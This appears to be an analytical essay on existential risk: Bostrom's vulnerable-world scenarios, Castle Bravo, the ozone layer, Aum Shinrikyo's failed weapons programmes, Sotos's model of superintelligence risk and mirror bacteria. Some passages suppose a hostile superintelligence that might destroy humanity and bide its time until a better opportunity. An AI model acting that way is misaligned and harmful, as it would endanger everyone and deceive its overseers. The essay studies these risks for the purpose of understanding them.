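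- Surprising strangelets (Type 0): a technology has a hidden risk, and its discovery leads by default to devastation by accident. In Bostrom's example, a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into “strange matter” and destroys the planet. He stresses that analysis gives this a negligible chance.

Of the four scenarios, only "easy nukes" requires people with unusual motives. The other three could ruin a civilisation in which everybody wants to live. Human motives therefore cannot be the only reason we have survived, and we must also have been lucky so far in what nature makes possible. Supporters of the claim about AI can accept this, but it weakens the simple explanation that people always had the ability to destroy civilisation and lacked only the desire.

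An agent with nonhuman motives would add most to the danger in the easy-nukes scenario, where the outcome depends on whether anyone able to cause mass destruction is willing to do it. A hostile agent that understood a hidden risk could also trigger it on purpose, whereas people stumble on such risks by accident and stop if they survive.

### Would an easy catastrophe have happened already?

In Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*, a form of water called ice-nine freezes any ordinary water it touches. Some people argue that any catastrophe that was easy to set off would already have happened by chance. By their reasoning, if ice-nine were easy to form, it should have formed by accident somewhere in the oceans.

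Nielsen finds the argument partly reasonable, but objects that someone with a deep understanding of water would not have to rely on chance. He claims only that dangerous weapons usually come from a directed search, not that ice-nine or easy nuclear weapons are probable.

He admits that he has done only basic checks on the chemistry of his imagined planet with magnesium sands, where fire is unknown but would be ruinous. Earth has a real but milder example. About two billion years ago, uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon sustained slow chain reactions by chance. No natural nuclear explosion is known, but humans produced a nuclear explosion within seven years of discovering fission.

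The argument from chance is much stronger where the same experiment has already happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, some with far more energy than any particle accelerator can reach, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. This is one reason physicists do not expect accelerators to destroy the planet. No such record exists for purified materials or machines that do not occur in nature.

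We also can't rely on whether an idea sounds plausible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen suspects that training shapes such intuitions. He thinks physicists and chemists have seen how much hidden potential matter has, while many economists have little feeling for it.

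This reply takes away one reason for reassurance, but it does not show that there is an easy way to cause a catastrophe. Scientists have run directed searches for more than a century and have not found one either. But they were mostly looking for useful things or for weapons a state could control, and few would have pursued an easy way to end civilisation.

### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had calculated a yield of 6 megatonnes, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15, because an ingredient they had expected to be inert took part in the reaction. Radioactive fallout reached people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Nielsen reports that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and many died, although the exact number is disputed.

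In 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists were wrong about Castle Bravo and not about the atmosphere.

The scientists did check whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as people who want to live should. But Bostrom doubts that this would always be enough. If they had found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and had needed ten more years to be sure, they would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not. He thinks it is unclear what they would have decided.

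Castle Bravo shows that the best experts can miss a large effect in a system they built. A somewhat better mind might have caught the error, and might notice similar gaps elsewhere. But the missed effect made an existing bomb two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and only a superpower could afford that bomb. It does not show that there are undiscovered effects that are both large and cheap to produce.

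### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as refrigerants and later as propellants in spray cans. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on ozone, told the Environment & Society Portal in *A huge variety of possibilities* that people had believed CFCs were absolutely safe. In 1973, a group led by James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever made of the two main types were still in the air. The group saw “no conceivable hazard” in them, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*.

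A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978. But in 1982 its National Academy of Sciences predicted that if production of the two main types continued at 1977 levels, ozone would fall by only 5 to 7 per cent, and public interest faded.

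Then in 1985 British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. Crutzen told Astrid Gräslund in *Paul J. Crutzen* (2000) that no model had predicted it. Scientists had overlooked reactions on ice particles that turn fairly stable chlorine compounds into highly reactive ones. The rate of ozone destruction also rises with the square of the chlorine concentration, so six times the natural amount of chlorine destroys ozone about 36 times as fast.

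In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals. NASA scientists later simulated a world without that agreement, in which emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, the rate before regulation (NASA Earth Observatory, *What Might Have Been*). By 2065, the simulated world had lost nearly two thirds of its ozone (Carlowicz, 2009, *New simulation shows consequences of a world without Earth's natural sunscreen*).

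Crutzen remarked that if chlorine had behaved like bromine, the ozone hole would have been global and year-round by the mid-1970s, when scientists were only beginning to study the problem. He credited luck more than wisdom for avoiding this. The New Republic's *What The Ozone Scare Can--and Can't--teach Us* describes a related possibility, in which companies had chosen bromine-based compounds instead of CFCs. Weight for weight, these compounds typically destroy 5 to 15 times as much ozone as the most common CFCs.

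*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* finds that satellites like today's could have detected human damage to the ozone layer by the late 1950s, about 30 years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. That early damage came mainly from carbon tetrachloride, an older solvent.

People's wish to live did not protect them until they knew about the danger, but then it worked fairly well. The head of DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, called the early findings "a load of rubbish", but The New Republic reports that the company later led the effort to replace CFCs, helped by its earlier research into alternatives. An agent that did not need the ozone layer would not have had this reason to stop making CFCs.

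However, the case is seriously limited as a precedent for AI. The damage took decades of production by a worldwide industry, and people bought the products because they were useful. The world was more fragile than anyone thought, but a small group with few resources could not have exploited that weakness.

### What survival proves

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 puts only a loose upper limit on the yearly risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear war, given that none has happened yet, is the same each year, and call this hazard rate *h*. The chance of *n* years without war is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which for small *h* is close to *e*^(−*hn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *h* at which *n* years without war would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Since *e*^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/*n*. For the 81 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that is about 3.7 per cent a year.

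Far lower rates fit the record too. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war is 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is 92 per cent. So the record favours the lower rate by only about two to one. Nielsen asks whether we can go another thousand years without nuclear war. The chance of that is 37 per cent at 0.1 per cent a year, but about one in 23,000 at 1 per cent.

The risk of nuclear war has not been constant. It probably fell once both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike and be used to retaliate, and it rose during crises. Counting only the years without nuclear war also ignores near misses. Bostrom notes that archives and retired officials have revealed many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, but scholars disagree about how close.

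More importantly for the claim about AI, humans controlled the weapons in all 81 of those years. For agents more capable than humans and without human motives, *n* is zero and the formula gives no bound.

Another problem, called observer selection, is that nobody would be here to count the years if a war had killed everyone. Every observer therefore finds a past without human extinction, whether the risk was high or low. Some philosophers conclude that our survival provides almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Others reply with John Leslie's story of a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. He could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose.

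The problem is smaller for collapse, because a collapse leaves survivors who can look back on it. Finding none in our recent past is therefore real evidence of safety, though it may mislead us a little, since a collapse also leaves fewer people to look back. Imagine 100 worlds like ours, half of which collapse and lose nine tenths of their people. The intact worlds then hold 91 per cent of the people still alive. If we should reason as though we were picked at random from all those people, which philosophers dispute, then finding ourselves in an intact world is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Nuclear war mainly threatens collapse rather than extinction. Crutzen told Gräslund that it could make “an awful world” but could not by itself wipe out the human race.

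## Aum Shinrikyo: the wish to end the world without the competence

The people who controlled nuclear weapons could have brought down civilisation but did not want to. The leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo came to want an apocalypse but could not cause one, despite having money, thousands of followers and about five years to try. If a lack of ability is all that holds such people back, Aum should have failed for reasons that more skill would have fixed.

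### From yoga studio to apocalypse

Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara, opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s, and the cult grew out of it. His early followers, some of whom became his inner circle, felt that their lives lacked purpose, according to Philipp Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult had about 4,000 members in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. EBSCO's *Aum Shinrikyo (religious movement)* puts its peak at around 50,000, mostly in Japan and Russia. The US State Department's *Country Report on Terrorism 2020* records that Japan recognised the cult as a religion in 1989 and withdrew that status after the 1995 attack.

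By 1985, Asahara was predicting an apocalypse. He first taught that his followers should avert it, later that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it.

The violence also grew in stages. In late 1988, a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. Some months later they killed a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and one-year-old son. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out these crimes. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier, and that members who had taken part found it hard to leave because they were now criminals.

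In 1990, the cult spent millions of dollars on a campaign for parliament and won hardly any votes. Bleek believes this defeat turned it from preparing for the apocalypse to trying to start one. Its search for weapons mixed science with science fiction. Members looked through the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium. It worked more seriously on chemical and biological weapons.

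According to *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023), Asahara wanted to provoke an apocalyptic war and emerge from it as a new Christ. Aum's plan therefore relied on governments, rather than the group itself, to do most of the killing.

### What the attacks did

In June 1994, the cult released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, killing about seven people and making several hundred ill. On 20 March 1995, it released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* reports twelve deaths in Tokyo and says that about 6,000 people sought medical attention, while Kallenborn and Ackerman report thirteen deaths. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news summary on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts the death toll for both cities at 20.

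The cult also attempted several biological attacks in and around Tokyo, none of which is known to have made anyone ill.

None of this came close to threatening civilisation, or even the Japanese state. Aum might not have come close even with far greater success. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that a terrorist nuclear explosion in New York would be catastrophic for the city but would not endanger humanity, except perhaps through a long chain of consequences.

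### Why the weapons programmes failed

The most detailed account comes from a study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. The study took several years and was based on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult (CNAS, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the study's early stages, says that apparently nobody had questioned these people in detail about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities had concentrated on the chemical weapons, which had killed people. The second edition, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), added analysis of the difficulties the cult ran into.

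Much of the trouble was a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had done doctoral studies in virology but had no experience with bacteria, which the work required. Danzig said at the study's launch that it takes “a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab”. The chemical programme, the one that killed people, depended less on this kind of skill.

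Secrecy made the problem worse. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers because the police might trace a purchase, so it had to use poor materials. It also kept the important work within a small circle, whose members exaggerated their progress to please Asahara. One man fell into a vat of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin and nearly drowned. He showed no sign of poisoning, but the cult did not give up on the toxin. Asahara eventually explained the failures by deciding that the United States had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

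Better policing could have stopped the cult much earlier. Neighbours of one of its buildings complained about a foul smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. CNAS reports that the study called the pursuit of the cult "remarkably lax". Even so, the police disrupted the cult's weapons programmes several times, once without knowing that the programmes existed. In 1990, police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, and the cult, expecting a raid, dismantled its weapons facilities.

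Researchers disagree about how reassuring the cult's failure is. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, stresses the cult's impressive resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation, and concludes that biological terrorism may be much harder than many had claimed. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but he blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and thinks future groups may be less inept. Danzig compares the situation to Russian roulette, in which most, but not all, of the chambers are empty.

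The record fits the idea that the cult lacked ability. A more competent group could have avoided its mistakes, and the cult did most harm where its skills better suited the work. But Bleek also thinks that the cult failed in several ways, any one of which would have prevented a successful biological attack. Correcting one mistake would therefore not have been enough. A cleverer leader would have needed sound judgement at every stage, as well as people with the right practical training.

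Aum's failure is much weaker evidence about how exploitable civilisation is. The cult would have failed even in a vulnerable world, because it couldn't manage far more modest tasks, so it never tested whether a small group could collapse civilisation.

### What most terrorists want

Aum was unusual even among violent groups. In *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people mostly join terrorist groups for belonging and status. He contrasts this with the "strategic model", in which terrorists have fixed political goals, turn to violence when other methods fail, and choose the attacks that best serve those goals.

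The essay relies heavily on the political scientist Max Abrahms, who listed seven habits of terrorist groups that contradict the strategic model. They almost never achieve their stated goals by attacking civilians. They do not use violence as a last resort, and they reject compromises that would give them much of what they demand. Their demands keep changing. They often carry out attacks anonymously, which leaves the target with nobody to make concessions to. They fight rival groups with the same programme, and they carry on after the original grievance has gone. Among 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4 per cent obtained their strategic demands.

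Studies of recruits suggest the same. The psychologist Ariel Merari's team interviewed the families of 32 Palestinian suicide bombers and found that the bombers had been much like other people in education, income and personality, and had shown no signs of being suicidal. Recruiters had placed them in cells of three to six people who promised one another that they would die. A study of former Colombian guerrillas found that those who stayed until their group disbanded did so partly because it met their social needs and made them feel important.

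If Branwen is right, most terrorists would have little reason to end civilisation even if they could, because doing so would destroy the community they joined for. This would help explain why so few have tried. But terrorists' poor success rate does not prove that they are insincere about their goals, since people can badly want something and still choose a hopeless way to get it.

The theory also explains Aum's followers better than its leaders. Many ordinary members joined for purpose and company, and those who worked in the weapons facilities often did not know what they were helping to make. Asahara and his inner circle did know, and they tried for years to kill large numbers of people. A dozen committed people were enough to keep the programmes going.

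### Who would press the button

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, points out in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) that most terrorists and states need humanity to continue in order to achieve their goals. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by destroying global society, and North Korea's rulers would have nothing left to rule after a nuclear winter.

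To find the exceptions, Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines that everyone on Earth has access to a “doomsday button” and asks who would press it on purpose. The paper considers five kinds of agent:

- Superintelligence, which might destroy humanity because people stood between it and its goals.
- Idiosyncratic actors, who have a private grievance or delusion. Torres thinks this group may contain the most potential attackers.
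- Ecoterrorists, who believe that nature would be better off without humans or without industry.
- Religious terrorists, above all those who believe that they are fighting the final battle of history.
- Rogue states, which are unlikely to want extinction but might impose a permanent tyranny.

Someone who deliberately caused human extinction would have to want everyone else to die and be willing to die too. Torres knows of no notable group that has met both conditions. Aum's members expected to survive their apocalypse, and the 39 members of the American cult Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 did not try to kill anyone else.

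Someone can want civilisation to collapse without wanting humanity to die out. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to end industrial society but not the human race. Torres also describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who lost a long dispute with his town over planning rules. In 2004, he armoured a bulldozer and spent two hours knocking down buildings, then shot himself, and nobody else died. Torres asks what such a man might do if he bore the same grudge against civilisation as a whole.

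In a later chapter, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres separates people's aims from their motives. The possible aims are killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting an apocalyptic war and causing extinction. Aum aimed to start an apocalyptic war, while Kaczynski aimed to end industrial civilisation.

Nobody seems to have counted the people who hold such aims. Kallenborn and Ackerman argue that among eight billion people, at least a handful almost certainly want to exterminate humanity. They take some comfort from the difficulty of acting alone, because anyone who needs collaborators has to find others who share the wish, and very few ideologies could unite a group around it. They name three: the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin, extreme environmentalism, and a form of utilitarianism in which only reducing suffering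 matters, so that a world with nobody left to suffer might be preferable. No violent group has openly adopted the third. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

Torres's button is less useful for estimating how many people would want to end the world. Torres thinks the two teenagers who carried out the 1999 Columbine school shooting would plausibly have pressed it, but that is a guess. Someone enraged at particular people may not want to kill everyone, and planning a shooting doesn't show that a person would use a weapon that would also kill anyone they still cared about.

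### When will and ability meet

If the wish to end civilisation and the ability to do it were each rare and unconnected, a large enough population would include a few people who had both by chance. There would be fewer if long training among colleagues screens out people who hate the world.

Education alone does not make people unwilling to kill. Kaczynski had been a mathematics professor, and one of Aum's senior members was a doctor. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that many terrorists are at least relatively well educated (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Aum's leaders had degrees too, but they lacked patience and sound judgement.

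The only other known attempt by a non-state attacker to make and spread a biological weapon of this kind came in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and politicians, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, but he died before any trial and some experts still doubt the case. Whoever sent the letters had skills that Aum lacked but a much smaller aim, choosing a few targets and including a warning to take antibiotics. This single case doesn't show that more capable attackers generally have smaller aims.

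The connection between wanting to end civilisation and being able to do it matters more once AI can supply the ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 people in a world of 8 billion have the wish and 80,000 have the ability. If the two traits are unconnected, the expected number of people with both is 0.008. If capable people are a hundred times less likely than others to have the wish, it is 0.00008. Now suppose that AI gives the ability to one person in a hundred, whatever their character. About eight people then have both traits in either case, which is a thousandfold increase in the first and a hundred-thousandfold increase in the second. The increase is larger where training and character had given us more protection, because ability no longer depends on them.

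Amodei worries about the “disturbed loner” who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill, because AI could raise that person to the level of a virologist with a doctorate, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI*. An AI that replaced collaborators would also remove the need for a shared ideology, and that need is the main reason Kallenborn and Ackerman are reassured.

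It is less clear how much AI would have helped Aum. The cult could have consulted an AI without alerting a supplier or a university, and the AI would have had no reason to flatter Asahara about the results. But the cult ignored plain evidence of failure, so it might have ignored good advice too. Researchers have begun to test whether AI can also pass on tacit knowledge to laboratory novices.

### Sotos's model

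If many people gain the ability to end civilisation, a hostile superintelligence may add little to the danger. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, makes this argument with a simple formula in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He starts by separating minds from the tools they control. Stalin's security apparatus killed about a million people in two years of peace, but Stalin could not have done this with the same brain in Switzerland. Sotos argues that the danger lies in the tools, and that people assisted by narrow but powerful software will be able to misuse them before any superintelligence exists.

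The formula applies Bostrom's reasoning about *N* capable people to each successive year. If each person has the same independent chance *P* of ending civilisation every year, the chance that civilisation survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ny*). The median lifespan is the time at which this chance falls to one half. For small *P*, it is about 0.69/(*N* × *P*) years.

If 3,000 such people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median time until one of them does so is 231 years. Adding one more person shortens it by 28 days. Sotos concludes that the first superintelligence could matter no more than the 3,001st molecular biologist, if it is no more likely than any one of them to end civilisation.

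The formula also applies to accidents. In an article on who would destroy the world, Torres calculates that if 500 people each had a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing a doomsday button by mistake, civilisation would have a 99 per cent chance of collapsing within the decade, however good their motives.

The fear about superintelligence, though, is that its *P* would be far higher than a biologist's, because it would lack the motives that keep the human figure low. Sotos considers this too, using a 2008 survey in which researchers gave a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100. To be generous to his opponents, he raises this to 5 per cent a year, which makes the machine equivalent to 50,000 extra people, each with a *P* of one in a million. He argues that we are more likely to see 50,000 people with that ability, and to see them sooner, than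 software that wants to kill us all.

Put into his formula, however, that one machine cuts the median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. Its effect depends on how many people are already dangerous:

| People able to end civilisation | Median lifespan | Loss from one more such person | Median after adding an agent with a 5% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 13 years |
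| 30,000 | 23 years | 7 hours | 9 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | 11 minutes | 3 years |

Sotos's conclusion holds only towards the bottom of the table, where people would soon end civilisation without any help. Even the original survey figure, spread evenly over the 92 years to 2100, would shorten the median in the top row by about 36 years. One of his examples also shows how much a single agent can matter. If 2,755 people and families were each rich enough to pay for the end of civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing it each year, the median would be 251 years. Raising just one of those yearly chances to 15 per cent would cut the median to 4.2 years.

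His argument therefore works only if *N* is very large. His figure of 180,000 is the number of people who published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, which he admits is only a proxy. Aum's experience suggests that it is a poor one, because Endo's scientific education was not enough for a much easier task. The figure also fits badly with recent history, since with 180,000 such people, civilisation would have had only about one chance in seven of lasting from 2015 to 2026. The number who could really do it may be a few dozen, or zero, and the smaller it is, the larger a hostile AI's share of the total risk would be.

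### Independence and constant risk

Sotos assumes that each person's chance of success is independent of everyone else's. But they all live in the same world, and if it contains no easy way to end civilisation, all of them will fail. Suppose there is an even chance that no such method exists, and that otherwise each of the 3,000 people has a yearly chance of two in a million. Each person's average yearly chance is still one in a million, but civilisation's chance of surviving 231 years rises from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. It never falls below 50 per cent, because there is an even chance that nobody can succeed.

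One published discovery, or one AI model without safeguards, could also give thousands of people the same ability in the same week. Hardship can push many people towards violence at once. Torres expects climate change and the loss of species to do this, since apocalyptic movements tend to grow when societies are under severe stress. *Beyond Misuse* argues that AI may create the conditions for political violence even if the attackers never use it, by disrupting work and institutions and by causing harm for which no particular person seems responsible.

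These pressures also undermine the assumption that risk stays constant, as does Sotos's own argument that better software will keep increasing the number of capable people. If *N* starts at 3,000 and doubles every ten years, the median lifespan falls from 231 years to about 41. But risk could also fall, because governments learn from failed attacks, and Kallenborn and Ackerman expect them to respond to dangerous new technologies with controls and better counterterrorism.

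A constant 5 per cent a year is an odd way to describe the risk from an AI, because its goals may be much the same from one year to the next, whereas human *P* is an average over many people with different lives and moods. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 10 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation. The risk in the first year is still 5 per cent, but with 3,000 dangerous people as before, civilisation's median lifespan is about 24 years instead of 13. If civilisation survived ten years, the chance that the AI is harmless would rise from one half to about three quarters. Those ten years would be much weaker evidence of harmlessness if the AI could wait for a better opportunity.

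## Mirror bacteria: a danger recognised before it could be built

Mirror bacteria are a better test than Aum Shinrikyo of whether a small group could exploit a weakness in the world, because Aum was too inept. They are hypothetical microbes whose molecules would all be mirror images of those in ordinary life. In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned that the microbes could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. Living things may have no defence against mirror bacteria, having never been exposed to them.

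### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts but can't be turned to match each other. Many molecules also come in two such forms. Louis Pasteur first demonstrated this property, called chirality or handedness, in 1848, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Ordinary chemistry usually yields both forms in equal amounts, but living things mostly use only one. They build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from units containing right-handed sugars, though nobody knows why life uses this combination.

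Handedness matters because molecules in living things work by fitting together. A mirror-image molecule often fits as badly as a left hand in a right-handed glove. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it. However, a mirror-image molecule may still trigger some of the body's receptors, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026).

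With suitable food and nothing else alive nearby, a mirror bacterium would behave just like its ordinary counterpart. But it could not evolve from existing life. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) explains that evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse a complex molecule such as DNA, let alone all of a cell's molecules at once. This weakens the argument that, because evolution has produced enormous numbers of microbes over billions of years, any easy catastrophe would already have happened by chance.

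### Why living things might have no defence

Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules. In people and other vertebrates, immune cells also cut up a germ's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror-image proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Scientists know less about the immune systems of plants and invertebrates, but these seem to have similar limits.

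Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that mirror bacteria would survive and multiply instead. Mirror bacteria could also infect an unusually wide range of species, because they might not need the special adaptations that limit many ordinary germs to certain hosts.

Outside the body, viruses and predators such as amoebae limit the growth of ordinary bacteria. The viruses could not infect a mirror bacterium, many predators might be unable to digest it, and most antibiotics made by rival microbes might not harm it. It could spread like an invasive species, and contaminated soil and water would keep exposing people, crops and wildlife to infection.

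Medicine would provide only limited protection. Mirror-image antibiotics would be far easier to make than mirror life, but The Straits Times points out that they would work much less well without help from the immune system. No one could treat every field and forest. Hanks quotes a technical report published with the warning, in which the scientists saw “little realistic prospect” of preventing the damage by releasing mirror-image viruses to attack the bacteria.

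### The warning in *Science*

The warning had 38 authors, including specialists in immunology, ecology, plant disease and the construction of artificial cells. They worked in nine countries, according to JCVI, the research institute founded by one of them, the geneticist Craig Venter. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. The technical report is 299 pages long.

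The group could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause deadly infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought even one that infected fewer species could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary.

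Most of the authors had at first doubted that the risk was serious, and they still called their analysis “necessarily uncertain”. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively (quoted in IFLScience). The group therefore claimed that a catastrophe was plausible but did not say how probable it was.

They thought the capability was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives 10 to 50 years, depending on how many steps prove difficult. Jack Szostak, one of the Nobel laureates, thought it was probably quite far off, but added, “If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?”

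The group also rejected the idea of building a mirror bacterium with safeguards, such as dependence on a nutrient found only in laboratories. Evolution or human error might defeat such safeguards, and someone could deliberately remove them with comparatively little effort.

### Would it starve?

A mirror bacterium would struggle to find food. Many nutrients in nature are handed, and it would have the wrong enzymes for most of them. Ordinary bacteria can use far more of the nutrients around them and might outgrow an escaped mirror bacterium, which would then soon die out.

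Adamala and colleagues reply that some nutrients have no handedness and that many bacteria grow well on these alone. They believe enough of these nutrients exist in a wide range of environments, including inside possible hosts. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* adds that mirror populations might grow even where food is scarce because they lack predators, and that scientists could engineer them to use more kinds of food.

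A population of bacteria grows when its cells divide faster than they die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil divide once a day on average and that viruses and predators kill them at the same rate, so their number stays level. Mirror bacteria that divided at a quarter of that rate but died at a tenth of it would increase by 15 per cent a day and double in about five days. If they divided at only a twentieth of the ordinary rate, their number would fall by 5 per cent a day and they would die out.

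Nobody knows the true rates. Ordinary bacteria would also compete for the nutrients that have no handedness, so a mirror population might grow at first and then level off. The food shortage is a real obstacle, but a mirror bacterium could still be harmful, especially if it found enough food inside a host that failed to fight it.

### Scientists who are not convinced

In September 2025, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine held a workshop on the subject at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that supports discussion of the risks. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the views of individual speakers, who did not reach a consensus. Karl Thompson said that significant evidence needed to assess the threat was lacking. Other participants asked whether mirror organisms could survive in the wild, how quickly immune systems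 would respond, and whether natural predators could eat them.

Nicholas Adams, who co-chaired the planning committee, suggested that natural barriers might prevent scientists from ever making a self-replicating mirror organism. He also warned of survivorship bias, since biologists' data come from organisms that exist today, while the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. Neal Devaraj, who had signed the warning, was among those who pointed out that right-handed amino acids occur in nature. Living things have therefore encountered some mirror-image parts, though never a whole mirror-image cell.

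The mismatch might also work against the bacterium. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, British scientific advisers noted that reversed molecules could help a microbe evade immunity but also hinder some of the ways bacteria infect cells. If ordinary germs cause disease largely because their molecules fit those of their hosts, a germ whose molecules don't fit may be less dangerous. Adamala and colleagues would answer that unchecked growth inside the body is likely to cause harm even without that fit.

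Some critics object mainly to the timescale. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, told Cara that going from mirror molecules to a living bacterium would be an enormous leap and that much of the discussion was speculative. Another expert, asked how seriously to take the threat, answered “Not at all”, because nobody had come close to making mirror life. These objections are a reason to worry less about the next few years, but they do not show that a mirror bacterium would be harmless if somebody eventually made one.

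The blog post *The Inverted Bacteria That Experts Think Might Kill Everyone* describes a search for detailed sceptical articles that found very few. The fullest was by David Manheim, who was initially sceptical but raised his estimate of the risk after examining the case closely. The shortage of rebuttals only weakly supports the warning, because scientists who think mirror life is generations away have little reason to answer a 299-page report.

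Nobody can prove whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous without making them, which is what the signatories want to prevent. Researchers could still reduce the uncertainty by testing how immune systems respond to individual mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce. The warning gives good reason to think that the living world may be seriously vulnerable to mirror bacteria, but nobody has confirmed it.

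### From a warning to rules

In February 2025, scientists, funders and policymakers met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on limits for early genetic engineering fifty years before. Nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. The Institut Pasteur in Paris hosted a larger conference that June. Two signatories wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had mirror life as a long-term goal.

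In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life “extraordinarily high” and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has called for a worldwide moratorium.

In July 2026, the United States barred federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, a category that covers work making biological agents more harmful. A footnote in *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), published by the US health agency ASPR, includes the creation of mirror organisms in this category. But CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not ban all privately funded work and that stopping such work would take further legislation. There is also no binding global ban.

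At the end of that month, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, still wrote that governments had not articulated policy responses. This is too strong after the American decision, but refusing to pay for research falls far short of a system that would detect a secret project. RAND, the research organisation that published their paper, has also proposed a prevention strategy. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argues that there are few reliable early warning signs and that the first successful experiment might already be too late for containment. RAND wants the United States to work with China in particular, because an agreement only among allies could provoke a race.

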